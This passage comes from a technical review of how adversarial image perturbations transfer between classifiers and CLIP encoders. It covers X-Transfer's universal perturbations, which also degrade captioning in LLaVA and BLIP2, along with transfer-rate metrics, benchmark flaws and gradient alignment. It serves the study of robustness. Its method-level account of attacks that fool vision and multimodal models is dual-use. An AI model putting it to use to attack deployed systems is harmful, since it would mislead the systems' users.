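Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, passed the mixture through a further non-linear projection and learned the directions with a greedy algorithm. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that a space learned on one network also worked on others. They also found that the space for a robust network contained the space for an ordinary one, and concluded that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

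The finding doesn't fully support that conclusion. Networks trained on the same images could share directions because of the data, but also because their layers and training methods are similar. To separate these causes, one would have to change the data while keeping the layers and training methods fixed, and then do the reverse. The class-means shift is clearer evidence that data alone can supply a shared direction, though only for handwritten digits.

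### One perturbation against many encoders

The strongest recent case involves CLIP models, which many vision systems now use as components. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. In zero-shot classification, which needs no further training, a user encodes a short description of each class and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's.

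In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimised a single perturbation against pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders, with an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255. They maximised the average difference between each encoder's vectors for the original and altered versions of ImageNet photographs, which requires no class labels. To save computation, each step used only a quarter of the pool, chosen mainly from the encoders that the perturbation was fooling least.

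They then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pools. They measured success as the share of the original score that the attack removes. For example, if accuracy falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the success rate is 75 per cent. In the table, "best earlier method" means the earlier method that did best in that row.

| Test | Best earlier method | One encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
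|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, average of eight datasets | 51.6% | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet only | 40.4% | 31.2% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Captions by BLIP2 | 13.0% | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Captions by LLaVA | 17.2% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |

Most of the gain comes from having many encoders rather than from the rule for choosing among them. Picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave an average of 66.9 per cent. The choice of photographs also mattered less than the number of encoders. When Huang and colleagues computed the perturbation on a different collection, MSCOCO, the average fell only from 69.2 to 65.4 per cent.

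The pool of 64 contains encoders trained on the same image collections as four of the nine target encoders. The other five targets came from OpenAI, which trained them on a collection that no encoder in the pools used. X-Transfer beat the earlier methods on all nine, so shared training images cannot fully explain its success.

Huang and colleagues tested four systems that caption pictures and answer questions about them, but the four use only two image encoders, so the evidence across tasks is narrower than it first appears. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share one encoder, and MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 share the other. Success also varied a lot. On VizWiz, a question-answering dataset, the perturbation from the pool of 64 lowered MiniGPT-4's score by only 4.0 per cent, while an earlier method lowered it by 8.7 per cent.

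Huang and colleagues also made targeted perturbations, meant to make every image match one chosen description. With the pool of 64 and ten descriptions, these succeeded on an average of 80.4 per cent of images in zero-shot classification, and 57.2 per cent for ImageNet.

### Class evidence or a pattern that drowns the image

A high fooling rate could have at least two explanations. The perturbation may move images along a direction that the model uses to tell classes apart, as the class-means shift does. Or its pattern may be so strong that the model responds mostly to it rather than to the photograph. We learn much about how the model separates classes only in the first case. In a linear model, the two cases differ only in degree, because the perturbation adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the photograph. In a deep network, a strong texture can also change how later layers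 respond to the photograph.

The minimum control is random noise of the same size, which tests whether the pattern matters at all. The early universal perturbations and procedural noise both fooled models far more often than random noise did. Huang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include random noise, but they do include AdvCLIP, an earlier universal perturbation. It lowered the encoders' scores by only about 3 per cent, so these encoders can at least tolerate some added patterns.

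Random noise has no stripes or bands, so even if v fools the model more often than noise does, it may still work by covering the image with a strong texture. A better control has the same contrast and the same mix of coarse and fine detail as v. The easiest one to make is −v, the same pattern with light and dark reversed. If v works by shifting class evidence, reversing it should remove much of the effect or push images towards different labels. For the class-means shift on a linear model, reversal moves each digit further into its own class. If v works as a strong texture, −v should fool the model about as often as v does.

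If a model gives almost every altered picture the same label, the photograph has little effect on the model's answer. Under X-Transfer, for example, one of OpenAI's encoders labelled 99.2 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-100 as "ray" and 76 per cent of a set of German traffic signs as a warning of snow or ice. On ImageNet, its most common label was "jay", which it gave to only 18 per cent of the pictures. A tester could also show the model the pattern alone, on a plain grey background, to see whether the label is the same.

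Neither explanation fully fits procedural noise. For about 80 per cent of the Perlin patterns, the model gave no single label to more than a tenth of the images, so the photograph still influenced the answer. But the patterns contain no information about any class. Co and colleagues think they disturb simple features that networks detect in their early layers and use for every class, such as edges and stripes. A few patterns did act like pictures of something. When the most successful Gabor pattern fooled the model, the answer was "window screen" 37.8 per cent of the time.

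The amount of detail in the photograph also seems to matter. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nearly all of their ten classes, but CIFAR-10's pictures are 32 pixels wide and STL-10's are 96. The encoders enlarge both before processing them, while the perturbation has detail at the full enlarged size. X-Transfer's success rate with the pool of 64 was 87.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 57.1 per cent on STL-10. The datasets differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if the pattern competes with the photograph.

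People can also check whether an alteration hides the object, which would change the correct label. The limit on the alteration's size, or budget, doesn't by itself determine whether the object stays recognisable. The ℓ2 perturbations of 2016 had about 4 per cent of the norm of a typical image, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a distortion of that size is often slightly visible. Co and colleagues add that coarse patterns are easier to see than fine ones at the same budget.

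A robust model, like a human reader, can show whether a perturbed photograph is still recognizable. Huang and colleagues tested their ℓ∞ perturbation on two CLIP encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, a sixth of the attack's. The perturbation lowered one encoder's score by only 13.4 per cent and the other's by 6.6 per cent. Enough of the photograph therefore remains under the pattern for a network to classify it, and ordinary encoders lose much more because they respond so strongly to the pattern.

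## How transfer between models is measured

Researchers who express transfer between models as a percentage differ in which images they count and which wrong answers they accept. A transfer rate of 40 per cent can therefore mean several things, some of which are weak evidence that the two models share anything.

### The formulas

Let A be the surrogate model, B the target model, x a clean image with correct label y, and x′ the same image after an attack on A. The raw success rate counts every error B makes:

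raw rate = (images with B(x′) ≠ y) / (all attacked images).

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this rate in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. The rate includes images that B would have misclassified without any attack.

The clean-correct rate removes those errors. It is the same fraction, computed only on images that every compared model classifies correctly when clean. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs this way for a benchmark named TA-Bench. They report B's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

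For a targeted attack with chosen label t, only that label counts:

targeted rate = (images with B(x′) = t) / (all attacked images).

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), many studies therefore report only untargeted transfer and never check which wrong classes the target model predicted.

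A low rate can also mean that B is hard to fool by any route. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divide by the success of the same kind of attack when the attacker computes it on B itself:

normalised rate = (success on B of attacks computed on A) / (success on B of attacks computed on B).

Finally, the same-mistake rate asks whether the two models agree on the wrong answer:

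same-mistake rate = (images with B(x′) = A(x′) ≠ y) / (all images counted).

In an invented example, an attacker uses model A to compute alterations to 1,000 photographs, then shows the altered photographs to model B. Before the attack, B misclassifies 100 of the photographs, and both models classify the other 900 correctly. After the attack, B misclassifies 460, including the original 100, so the attack has caused 360 new errors. It fools A on 750 of the 900, including all 360 that fool B, and on 90 of the 900 B gives the same wrong label as A. When the attacker computes the attack on B itself, B misclassifies 720 of the 900.

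| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |
| Clean-correct success | 360 / 900 | 40% |
| Normalised success | 40% / 80% | 0.5 |
| Success among images that fooled A | 360 / 750 | 48% |
| Same mistake, among clean-correct images | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Same mistake, among images that fooled A | 90 / 750 | 12% |
| Same mistake, among successful transfers | 90 / 360 | 25% |

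*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the version that gives 48 per cent here, under the name "fooling rate". This differs from the fooling rate of a universal perturbation, which is calculated over all images and involves no surrogate.

### How the choice of formula changes real results

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues includes an adversarially trained network as a target. On this network, the one-step fast gradient sign method had a raw success rate of 40.0 per cent, and a ten-step version had 39.7 per cent. MEF, the strongest gradient-refining attack, reached only 47.6 per cent, although it fooled most of the undefended networks on over 80 per cent of images. Because the rate differs so little between weak and strong attacks, it probably consists mostly of clean errors, which the network makes without any attack. The targeted results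 fit this reading. L2T, an attack that picks new combinations of image transformations at each step, had a raw untargeted rate of 48.6 per cent on the same network but produced the chosen label on only 0.2 per cent of images.

The benchmark's averages also include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The ten-step attack's listed average success rate over thirteen models is 27.7 per cent. Excluding the surrogate, on which its success rate is 99.6 per cent, the average is 21.7 per cent.

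A weakness of normalising is that the result depends on how good the attack on B is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD) and with OPS, an attack designed to transfer, which computes gradients under random transformations and perturbations. With a vision transformer as surrogate and a ResNet-50 as target, PGD transferred on 7.4 per cent of images and OPS on 6.8 per cent. When computed directly on the ResNet-50, PGD fooled it on 32.2 per cent of images and OPS on only 13.4 per cent. The normalised rates are therefore 0.23 for PGD and 0.51 for OPS, which makes OPS look about twice as transferable even though it transferred slightly less often.

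### Models that make different mistakes

Two models that misclassify the same altered photograph may give it different wrong labels, such as "dog" and "frog". In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They counted only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that the surrogate, the model used to craft the attack, misclassified afterward. The target, the other model, then either gives the correct label, makes the same mistake as the surrogate, or makes a different mistake.

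The study used three datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. In most successful transfers, both models made the same mistake. Pairs of models with more transfer overall also made the same mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99 in every setting plotted.

Different mistakes were common too, even between nearly identical networks. Waseda and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and the same starting weights, so the networks differed only because of random events during training, such as the order of the images. Under one-step targeted attacks on STL-10, about 20 per cent of the images that fooled one network led the other to a different wrong label. Some images also led a network and an earlier version of itself to different wrong labels. Allowing larger perturbations made the networks share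 the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or rose.

Waseda and colleagues reported full counts for a ten-step targeted attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a random target class for each image. They computed the adversarial images first on a ResNet-18 alone and then on a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, and tested both sets on a VGG-16.

| Attack computed on | Images that fooled ResNet-18 | VGG-16 correct | VGG-16 different mistake | VGG-16 same mistake |
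|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

In the first row, 676 images transferred, and VGG-16 gave the same wrong label as ResNet-18 for 63 per cent of them. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would give a match about 11 per cent of the time. Similarity between classes, such as cats and dogs, can't explain most of the matches, because the attack targeted random classes.

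In the second row, agreement rises to 80 per cent of transfers. The transfer rate among images that fooled ResNet-18 rises from 14.7 to 35.1 per cent, partly because the joint attack fooled ResNet-18 on a third fewer images. The share of all 5,000 images that fooled both networks rises less, from 13.5 to 21.2 per cent.

These counts bear on whether the attacks form a family across models. The rule that both models misclassify the image covers all 676 transfers in the first row. The stricter rule that both models give the same wrong label covers only 426, but it is much more useful for prediction. In the other 250, the target gives a different wrong label from the surrogate, which is evidence against expecting it to repeat the surrogate's error.

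When two models make different mistakes on the same adversarial image, their weaknesses may still be related. One perturbation may push the image out of its correct class in both models, but into a different wrong class in each. The two errors can also be separate. With access to both networks, Waseda and colleagues altered each image so that ResNet-18 would assign it to one random class and VGG-16 to another. This worked on more than 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images. Each of those images fools both networks only because the attacker combined two attacks in it. Waseda and colleagues attribute both same and different mistakes to fragile patterns in the data, which models may use in similar or different ways.

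Averages over pairs of models also don't show whether the same images fool different targets. If an attack fools each of two targets on half the images, the two halves may be the same photographs or entirely different ones. Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 target models and found that no single adversarial image fooled all 18. The targets included ordinary convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another), and spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as some models of the brain do.

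With a ResNet-50 as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, projected gradient descent had a fooling rate of 49.0 per cent on DenseNet-121, 12.2 per cent on Inception v3 and 2.3 per cent on a mid-sized vision transformer. An average of the three would describe none of them well. Yu and colleagues propose counting how many models each image fools or, more strictly, counting a success only when the image fools every target. However, they chose photographs that the seven surrogate models classified correctly, so some of the transfers they report to other models may be photographs that those models misclassify even without the attack.

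### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Researchers usually publish transfer rates to show that a new attack beats older ones. Three reviews found that many of these comparisons favour the new method, which also makes it hard to tell how much transfer is possible between two models.

Li and colleagues re-tested more than thirty methods on ten main models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Three of the methods, VT, IR and TAIG, compute many gradients at each step on slightly altered copies of the image and average them. Their inventors credited their gains in transfer to other ideas. When Li and colleagues gave a plain attack the same kinds of copies and the same number of gradient computations, it did better than all three. The averaging probably produced most of the gain.

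An improvement can also vanish when the rest of the attack gets better. NAA, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, lowered the target models' average accuracy from 91.6 to 72.7 per cent when added to a basic step-by-step attack. Li and colleagues then searched for the best combination of existing techniques, such as resizing and shifting the image, adding noise, and giving each step some momentum from the previous ones. That combination alone lowered accuracy to 42.4 per cent, and adding NAA left it at 42.6.

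The ranking of the methods also changed with the surrogate. When added to the basic attack, another feature-based method, FIA, beat NAA when the surrogate was a ResNet-50 or a VGG-19, and NAA won with every other surrogate. Many earlier papers tested only older convolutional networks like these, so their rankings may not hold for vision transformers.

Deployed models usually resize and crop a picture before processing it, but many researchers leave this step out. Including it made a small difference in TA-Bench, where the targets' average accuracy against the basic attack from a ResNet-50 rose from 86.2 to 87.8 per cent.

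*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, found that some comparisons were between attacks with access to different information. For example, ODS-RGF uses surrogate models to choose the images it sends to the target, but its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues added the same surrogates to Square Attack by first trying ordinary transfer, then running Square Attack only on the images on which that failed. This combination needed an average of 117 queries, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF.

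They also objected to stopping every attack after the same number of steps, often ten for untargeted attacks. A step takes more computation in some attacks than in others, and an attacker with time to spare would keep going. One targeted attack, MIDI-FGSM, went from under 20 per cent success on a DenseNet-201 to nearly 80 per cent when they let it run longer. Success on the surrogate can't be used to decide when to stop, because it reached 100 per cent almost at once, while success on the target was still rising. Against an adversarially trained target, the best stopping point was around ten steps, so running every attack for longer isn't a safe rule either.

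Stopping too soon can also hide transfer when an attack looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, because the image ends up barely across the decision boundary. Waseda and colleagues tried two such attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the images hardly transferred, even to a version of the surrogate from round 80 of its 100 training rounds. A low transfer rate from such an attack is therefore weak evidence that two models have separate vulnerabilities.

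The problem persisted in 2026. In the tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, VMI-FGSM, an older method that steadies the gradient by sampling around the image, averaged 52.7 per cent. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3 and 39.9 per cent. Papers on newer attacks that transform the image often compared them only with gradient-refining attacks, which tend to be weaker.

Even careful benchmarks can report very different transfer rates for the same attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues and Wang, Zheng and colleagues both ran OPS from a ResNet-50 at 16/255, using the same published code. The first group reported rates of 90.6 per cent on a vision transformer and 96.3 per cent on Swin, a transformer that relates patches within shifting windows, while the second reported 65.0 and 67.2 per cent. The first group measured the rate over all images, and the second only over images the target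 classified correctly before the attack. This difference can't explain the gap, because the two targets would have to misclassify more than 70 per cent of unaltered photographs. More likely, the groups used different versions of the target models.

### Large budgets: shared weakness or damaged images

Most transfer studies use a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for attacks on CIFAR-10. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this is too large, because a change of that size may disrupt the picture's content enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a particular weakness. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255, and tested both budgets on 500 ImageNet-style photographs that all the compared models classified correctly.

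Two of their results make a striking contrast. At 16/255, plain projected gradient descent fooled ordinary classifiers on 78.5 per cent of images on average. At 4/255, the best average was 14.3 per cent. But the budget isn't the only difference between the two experiments. The higher figure comes from an adversarially trained Swin surrogate and averages four ordinary targets, one of which is also a Swin. The lower one comes from OPS, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate and three targets. With the attack and surrogate held fixed, the effect of the budget is easier to see:

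| Attack and surrogate | 16/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| OPS, ordinary ResNet-50 | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| Projected gradient descent, ordinary ResNet-50 | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, adversarially trained Swin | 78.5% | no matching average |

For the last row, the closest figure at the small budget is 5.6 per cent, the share of images on which projected gradient descent from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also describe transfer between robust and ordinary classifiers at 4/255 as generally weak.

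The fall in OPS's success from 71.9 to 14.3 per cent would be expected whether large perturbations simply damage the image or the two models share a direction of weakness. In the linear account, cutting the budget to a quarter also cuts the shift in the target's score to a quarter, so fewer images cross the boundary even if the models share the direction as much as before. OPS still fooled its surrogate on 96.4 per cent of images at 4/255, but it had chosen the direction to suit that model, and other models respond to it less.

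The 6.2 per cent in the table is evidence against plain image damage as the explanation for transfer. Those perturbations also had a budget of 16/255, yet ordinary classifiers labelled nearly all of the images correctly. In the procedural-noise experiments, random noise of this size also did little harm, but Perlin patterns did a great deal, even though they were generated without using any model. The budget is therefore a poor measure of damage, because some patterns are far more disruptive than others of the same maximum size. The perturbations from the robust surrogate might be among the more disruptive ones.

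Targeted attacks distinguish better between the two explanations. Damage to an image may make a model misclassify it, but is unlikely to make the model choose one particular label out of a thousand. In targeted tests at 16/255 by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 11.7 per cent with OPS and 0.0 per cent with projected gradient descent. Because these rates are lower than the untargeted ones, they take the untargeted rates to overstate true transfer. Still, 11.7 per cent is over a hundred times the rate expected from choosing labels at random.

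Their classifier attacks also ran for only ten steps, which is short for a targeted attack; Wang, Ge and colleagues allowed 300. L2T attacks built on a ResNet-50 at the same perturbation budget made Swin give the chosen label on 84.3 per cent of images, VGG-16 on 80.5 per cent and a vision transformer on 41.5 per cent. Image damage can't plausibly account for these rates, so at least some large-budget transfer between ordinary classifiers comes from directions that push both models towards the same label.

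Similar evidence exists for robust surrogates, though not for the 78.5 per cent result itself, which is untargeted. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that networks trained to resist only small perturbations are much better surrogates for targeted attacks, including attacks on other architectures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that slightly robust surrogates helped untargeted attacks a little and targeted ones dramatically. If robust surrogates worked mainly by damaging the picture, they should help untargeted attacks more.

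Raising the perturbation budget probably lets a partly shared direction push more images across the target model's decision boundary, and also allows patterns that disrupt many models without pushing images toward a particular class. An untargeted transfer rate at 16/255 combines both effects. Lowering the budget to 4/255 reduces both, so a high rate there is good evidence of a shared weakness, but a low rate may only mean that the shared part was too weak to reach the boundary.

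## What makes two models share an attack

A perturbation computed on one model is usually only partly effective against another. Whether it fools the second model depends on how effective it is there and how large a change the attacker can make. For small perturbations, this effectiveness can be measured by the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients, called the gradient alignment. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this measure in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested it on a range of small classifiers.

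### How much of an attack carries over

Let g_A be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image, and g_B the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. If the target's loss is close to linear near the image, a perturbation δ raises it by δ·g_B. The attacker doesn't know g_B, so the best available choice is the perturbation that does most damage to the surrogate. Under an ℓ2 budget, this is a step of length ε straight along the surrogate's gradient:

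δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖.

The target's loss then rises by

δ·g_B = ε · (g_A·g_B) / ‖g_A‖ = ε‖g_B‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target would step along g_B instead and raise the loss by ε‖g_B‖. The gradient alignment, cos θ, is therefore the fraction of the white-box attack's effect that remains after transfer. At an alignment of 0 the attack does nothing to the target, and at a negative alignment it makes the target more confident in the correct label.

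Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation against the surrogate is the fast gradient sign step. This step raises the target's loss at pixel values where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. If the signs agree on pixel values that make up 60 per cent of the target's total absolute gradient, the transferred attack has 60 − 40 = 20 per cent of the white-box effect.

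In the earlier example with 25 orthogonal adversarial directions, the attacker needed only a fifth of the largest possible rise in loss. A transferred attack on that model therefore works if the alignment is at least 0.2, which allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. In the linear approximation, an attack transfers when the surrogate's gradient points into the target's cone of adversarial directions, so a target with a large family of these directions around an image is also easier to fool with attacks made on other models. An alignment of 0.2 still requires some similarity between the models, because two random directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit typically have an alignment of only about 0.03.

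### Gradient size, alignment and stability

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors in transfer. Two come directly from the formula: the length of the target's gradient, which limits the damage an attack from any surrogate can do, and the gradient alignment. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they measure by retraining the surrogate on fresh samples of the same kind of data and computing the variance of its loss at the attacked image. If the variance is high, the attack has probably exploited an irregularity in the loss surface that came from one particular training set, and the target is unlikely to share it.

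The researchers tested these factors on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, using linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. They trained the targets and surrogates on separate sets of these images. For each type of classifier, they built one version with strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the learned function simple, and one with weak or no regularisation.

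Strong regularisation made a model harder to fool but a better surrogate. For every type of classifier that could be attacked directly, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. As surrogates, these versions had less variable losses, and their attacks transferred better on average. This held even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Gradient alignment was also significantly correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, as expected from the derivation. Experiments on detecting Android malware confirmed the main findings.

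Gradient alignment can be compared between any two models, but Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient size or loss variability across different types of classifier. For example, the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool. Their classifiers are also small and distinguish only two classes, so the linear approximation probably fits them better than it fits a large image network.

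Random forests show that attacks can transfer without any gradient alignment. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, yet small perturbations computed on most of the other classifiers still fooled the forests. One tree, for example, predicted "8" whenever a certain pixel value was above 0.002, and an attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold in every tree. On the malware data, where the attacks could change only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

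### The distance between decision boundaries

Gradient alignment, cos θ, also determines how far an image must move along the surrogate's gradient before the target misclassifies it. If the target's nearest decision boundary is a distance D away, the linear approximation puts it D/cos θ away in that direction. When D is 1.64, an attack with a perturbation budget of 5 transfers if the alignment is at least 0.33, but a budget of 2 requires an alignment of at least 0.82. Two models can therefore seem to share most attacks at one budget and few at another.

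Tramèr and colleagues measured such distances on MNIST without assuming that the models were linear. They moved each digit along the adversarial direction computed on one neural network and recorded where that network and a second one changed their answers. The first network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. An attack that only just fools the first network must be about 20 per cent longer, on average, to be sure of fooling the second. The attacks in that study had a length of 5, so they usually went far beyond both boundaries. The gap between boundaries also helps explain why the smallest possible attacks barely transferred in the tests by Waseda and colleagues.

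When the target had been adversarially trained, the average gap grew to 0.63, but the total distance of 2.27 was still less than half the length of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had hardly moved the boundary. They thought it stopped white-box attacks mainly by distorting the gradient, as one-step training also did to Inception v3. They tested the early form of adversarial training from 2014, so the figure doesn't apply to networks trained against projected gradient descent.

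The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack. When the researchers moved a digit towards the nearest test image of another class, the boundary of a logistic classifier was about 4 away, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. This suggests that these models share attacks largely because they divide the space of images similarly. But the support vector machine's boundary was much farther from the other models' boundaries along the adversarial directions computed on it, possibly because it learned each digit with a separate classifier. The distances are averages, so the gap may be much larger than 0.32 for some digits.

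### Network similarity as a predictor

Measuring gradient alignment requires access to both models, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, so it would be useful if a more general kind of similarity could predict transfer. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tried to predict it from the similarity of networks' representations, the internal activations that encode an image. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment. This method measures how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of images in a set, then compares these similarities with those in a layer of another network. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

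The similarity scores for pairs of networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Klause and Bunzel compared them with the transfer rates of 14 attack settings, using four kinds of correlation, and found no attack for which similarity consistently predicted transfer. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks designed for phones, yet black-box attacks transferred between them at one of the lowest rates. A second similarity score, which compared only layers at about the same relative depth, predicted transfer no better.

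A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network predicted transfer to within one percentage point for 96 per cent of test cases with targeted black-box attacks, but for only 8 per cent over all targeted attacks. The number of layers is also almost enough to identify a network, so the tree may just have learned which targets are easy to fool.

The transfer rates are hard to trust. Attacks succeeded about 87 per cent of the time on the networks they were computed for, but transferred attacks averaged 92 to 94 per cent in eight of the 14 settings. Attacks rarely work better on networks they weren't computed for, so something other than transfer has probably raised these rates. This also weakens the study's other main finding, that small networks such as AlexNet are the best surrogates and large ones are the easiest targets. However, Demontis and colleagues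 found a similar pattern within each type of classifier.

There is also reason to expect this kind of similarity to be a weak predictor. Centred kernel alignment compares how networks respond to ordinary photographs, while an attack depends on how they respond to a tiny change in an unusual direction. Two networks could group photographs similarly and still have gradients that point in different directions.

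### Robust surrogates and one-way transfer

How a network was trained appears to matter more. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed attacks on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and an attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

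| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more for both kinds of target, and the difference was far larger when the targets were adversarially trained too. These raw accuracies can be compared fairly within a column, where the targets and photographs are the same, but not across a row, because adversarially trained networks usually make more errors on clean photographs. Awad and colleagues take the 13.16 per cent as a sign that adversarial training gives networks a shared vulnerability. They may be right, but at this budget part of the effect could also come from the perturbation degrading the picture.

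Transfer was also unequal between ordinary and adversarially trained models. Attacks from ordinary surrogates left adversarially trained targets with 48.09 per cent accuracy, while attacks from adversarially trained surrogates left ordinary targets with only 26.58 per cent. Gradient size can explain this difference, because adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, which makes the target's gradient smaller. The smoother loss of a robust surrogate probably contributes too. Gradient alignment can't explain the difference, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. The surrogates and targets had different architectures, though, so the table doesn't show what happens when the same two networks swap roles.

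Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, did swap them, using three CLIP image encoders. Their attack keeps the predicted label the same but changes the heatmap showing which parts of the picture support it. They measured how much the heatmap's most important patches overlapped before and after the attack, so lower overlap means a stronger effect.

| Attack computed on | Overlap on ViT-B/32 | Overlap on ViT-B/16 | Overlap on ViT-L/14 |
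|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Attacks from ViT-B/32, which divides the picture into the largest patches, transferred best, and those from ViT-L/14, the largest encoder, transferred worst. ViT-B/32 was also the least affected by attacks computed on itself. It may respond less to small changes, which would fit the idea that a good surrogate is often a difficult target. The table has no comparison with random noise, so any slight change to the picture might produce an overlap of 0.86. The results concern explanations rather than wrong labels, so they may not hold for ordinary adversarial examples.

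### From neural networks to hand-built features

If attacks depended only on what neural networks learn, they should do little to a classifier whose features people designed. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this with histograms of oriented gradients, an older method that divides an image into small cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. (These gradients are changes in brightness across the image, not gradients of a loss.) The researchers computed attacks on a VGG-16 network and tried them on four kinds of classical classifier that used these features.

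At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6 to 59.1 per cent of its original value. The same attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network, by 14.4 per cent. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-built features offer no protection against transferred attacks.

Their larger numbers are hard to interpret because the attacks were applied to the same images that the classifiers had trained on, and some classifiers had largely memorised them. One support vector machine had an accuracy of 33.4 per cent on images held out of training but 74.3 per cent in the main results. Its fall to 31.0 per cent under attack may partly mean that the altered images no longer matched the memorised ones. Memorisation matters less for the linear support vector machine, whose accuracy was about the same on held-out images (41.3 per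 cent) as in the main results (42.0 per cent). Its accuracy fell to 27.4 per cent under attack, but without a test of random noise of the same size, it isn't clear how much of that fall came from the direction of the perturbation.

The one-step attack did more damage than ten steps of projected gradient descent in all 32 comparisons and on AlexNet, although projected gradient descent was much more effective on VGG-16 itself. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of VGG-16 that the other classifiers lack. This agrees with the finding that attacks relying on irregularities in the surrogate's loss transfer poorly. The one-step attack also changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while projected gradient descent may change some by less, so larger perturbations could explain part of the difference.

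### Fragile models that share no attack

Two models can both be easy to fool and still have almost perpendicular gradients. This happened in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues in which the signs of two central pixel values, x₁ and x₂, identified a digit as a 3 or a 7.

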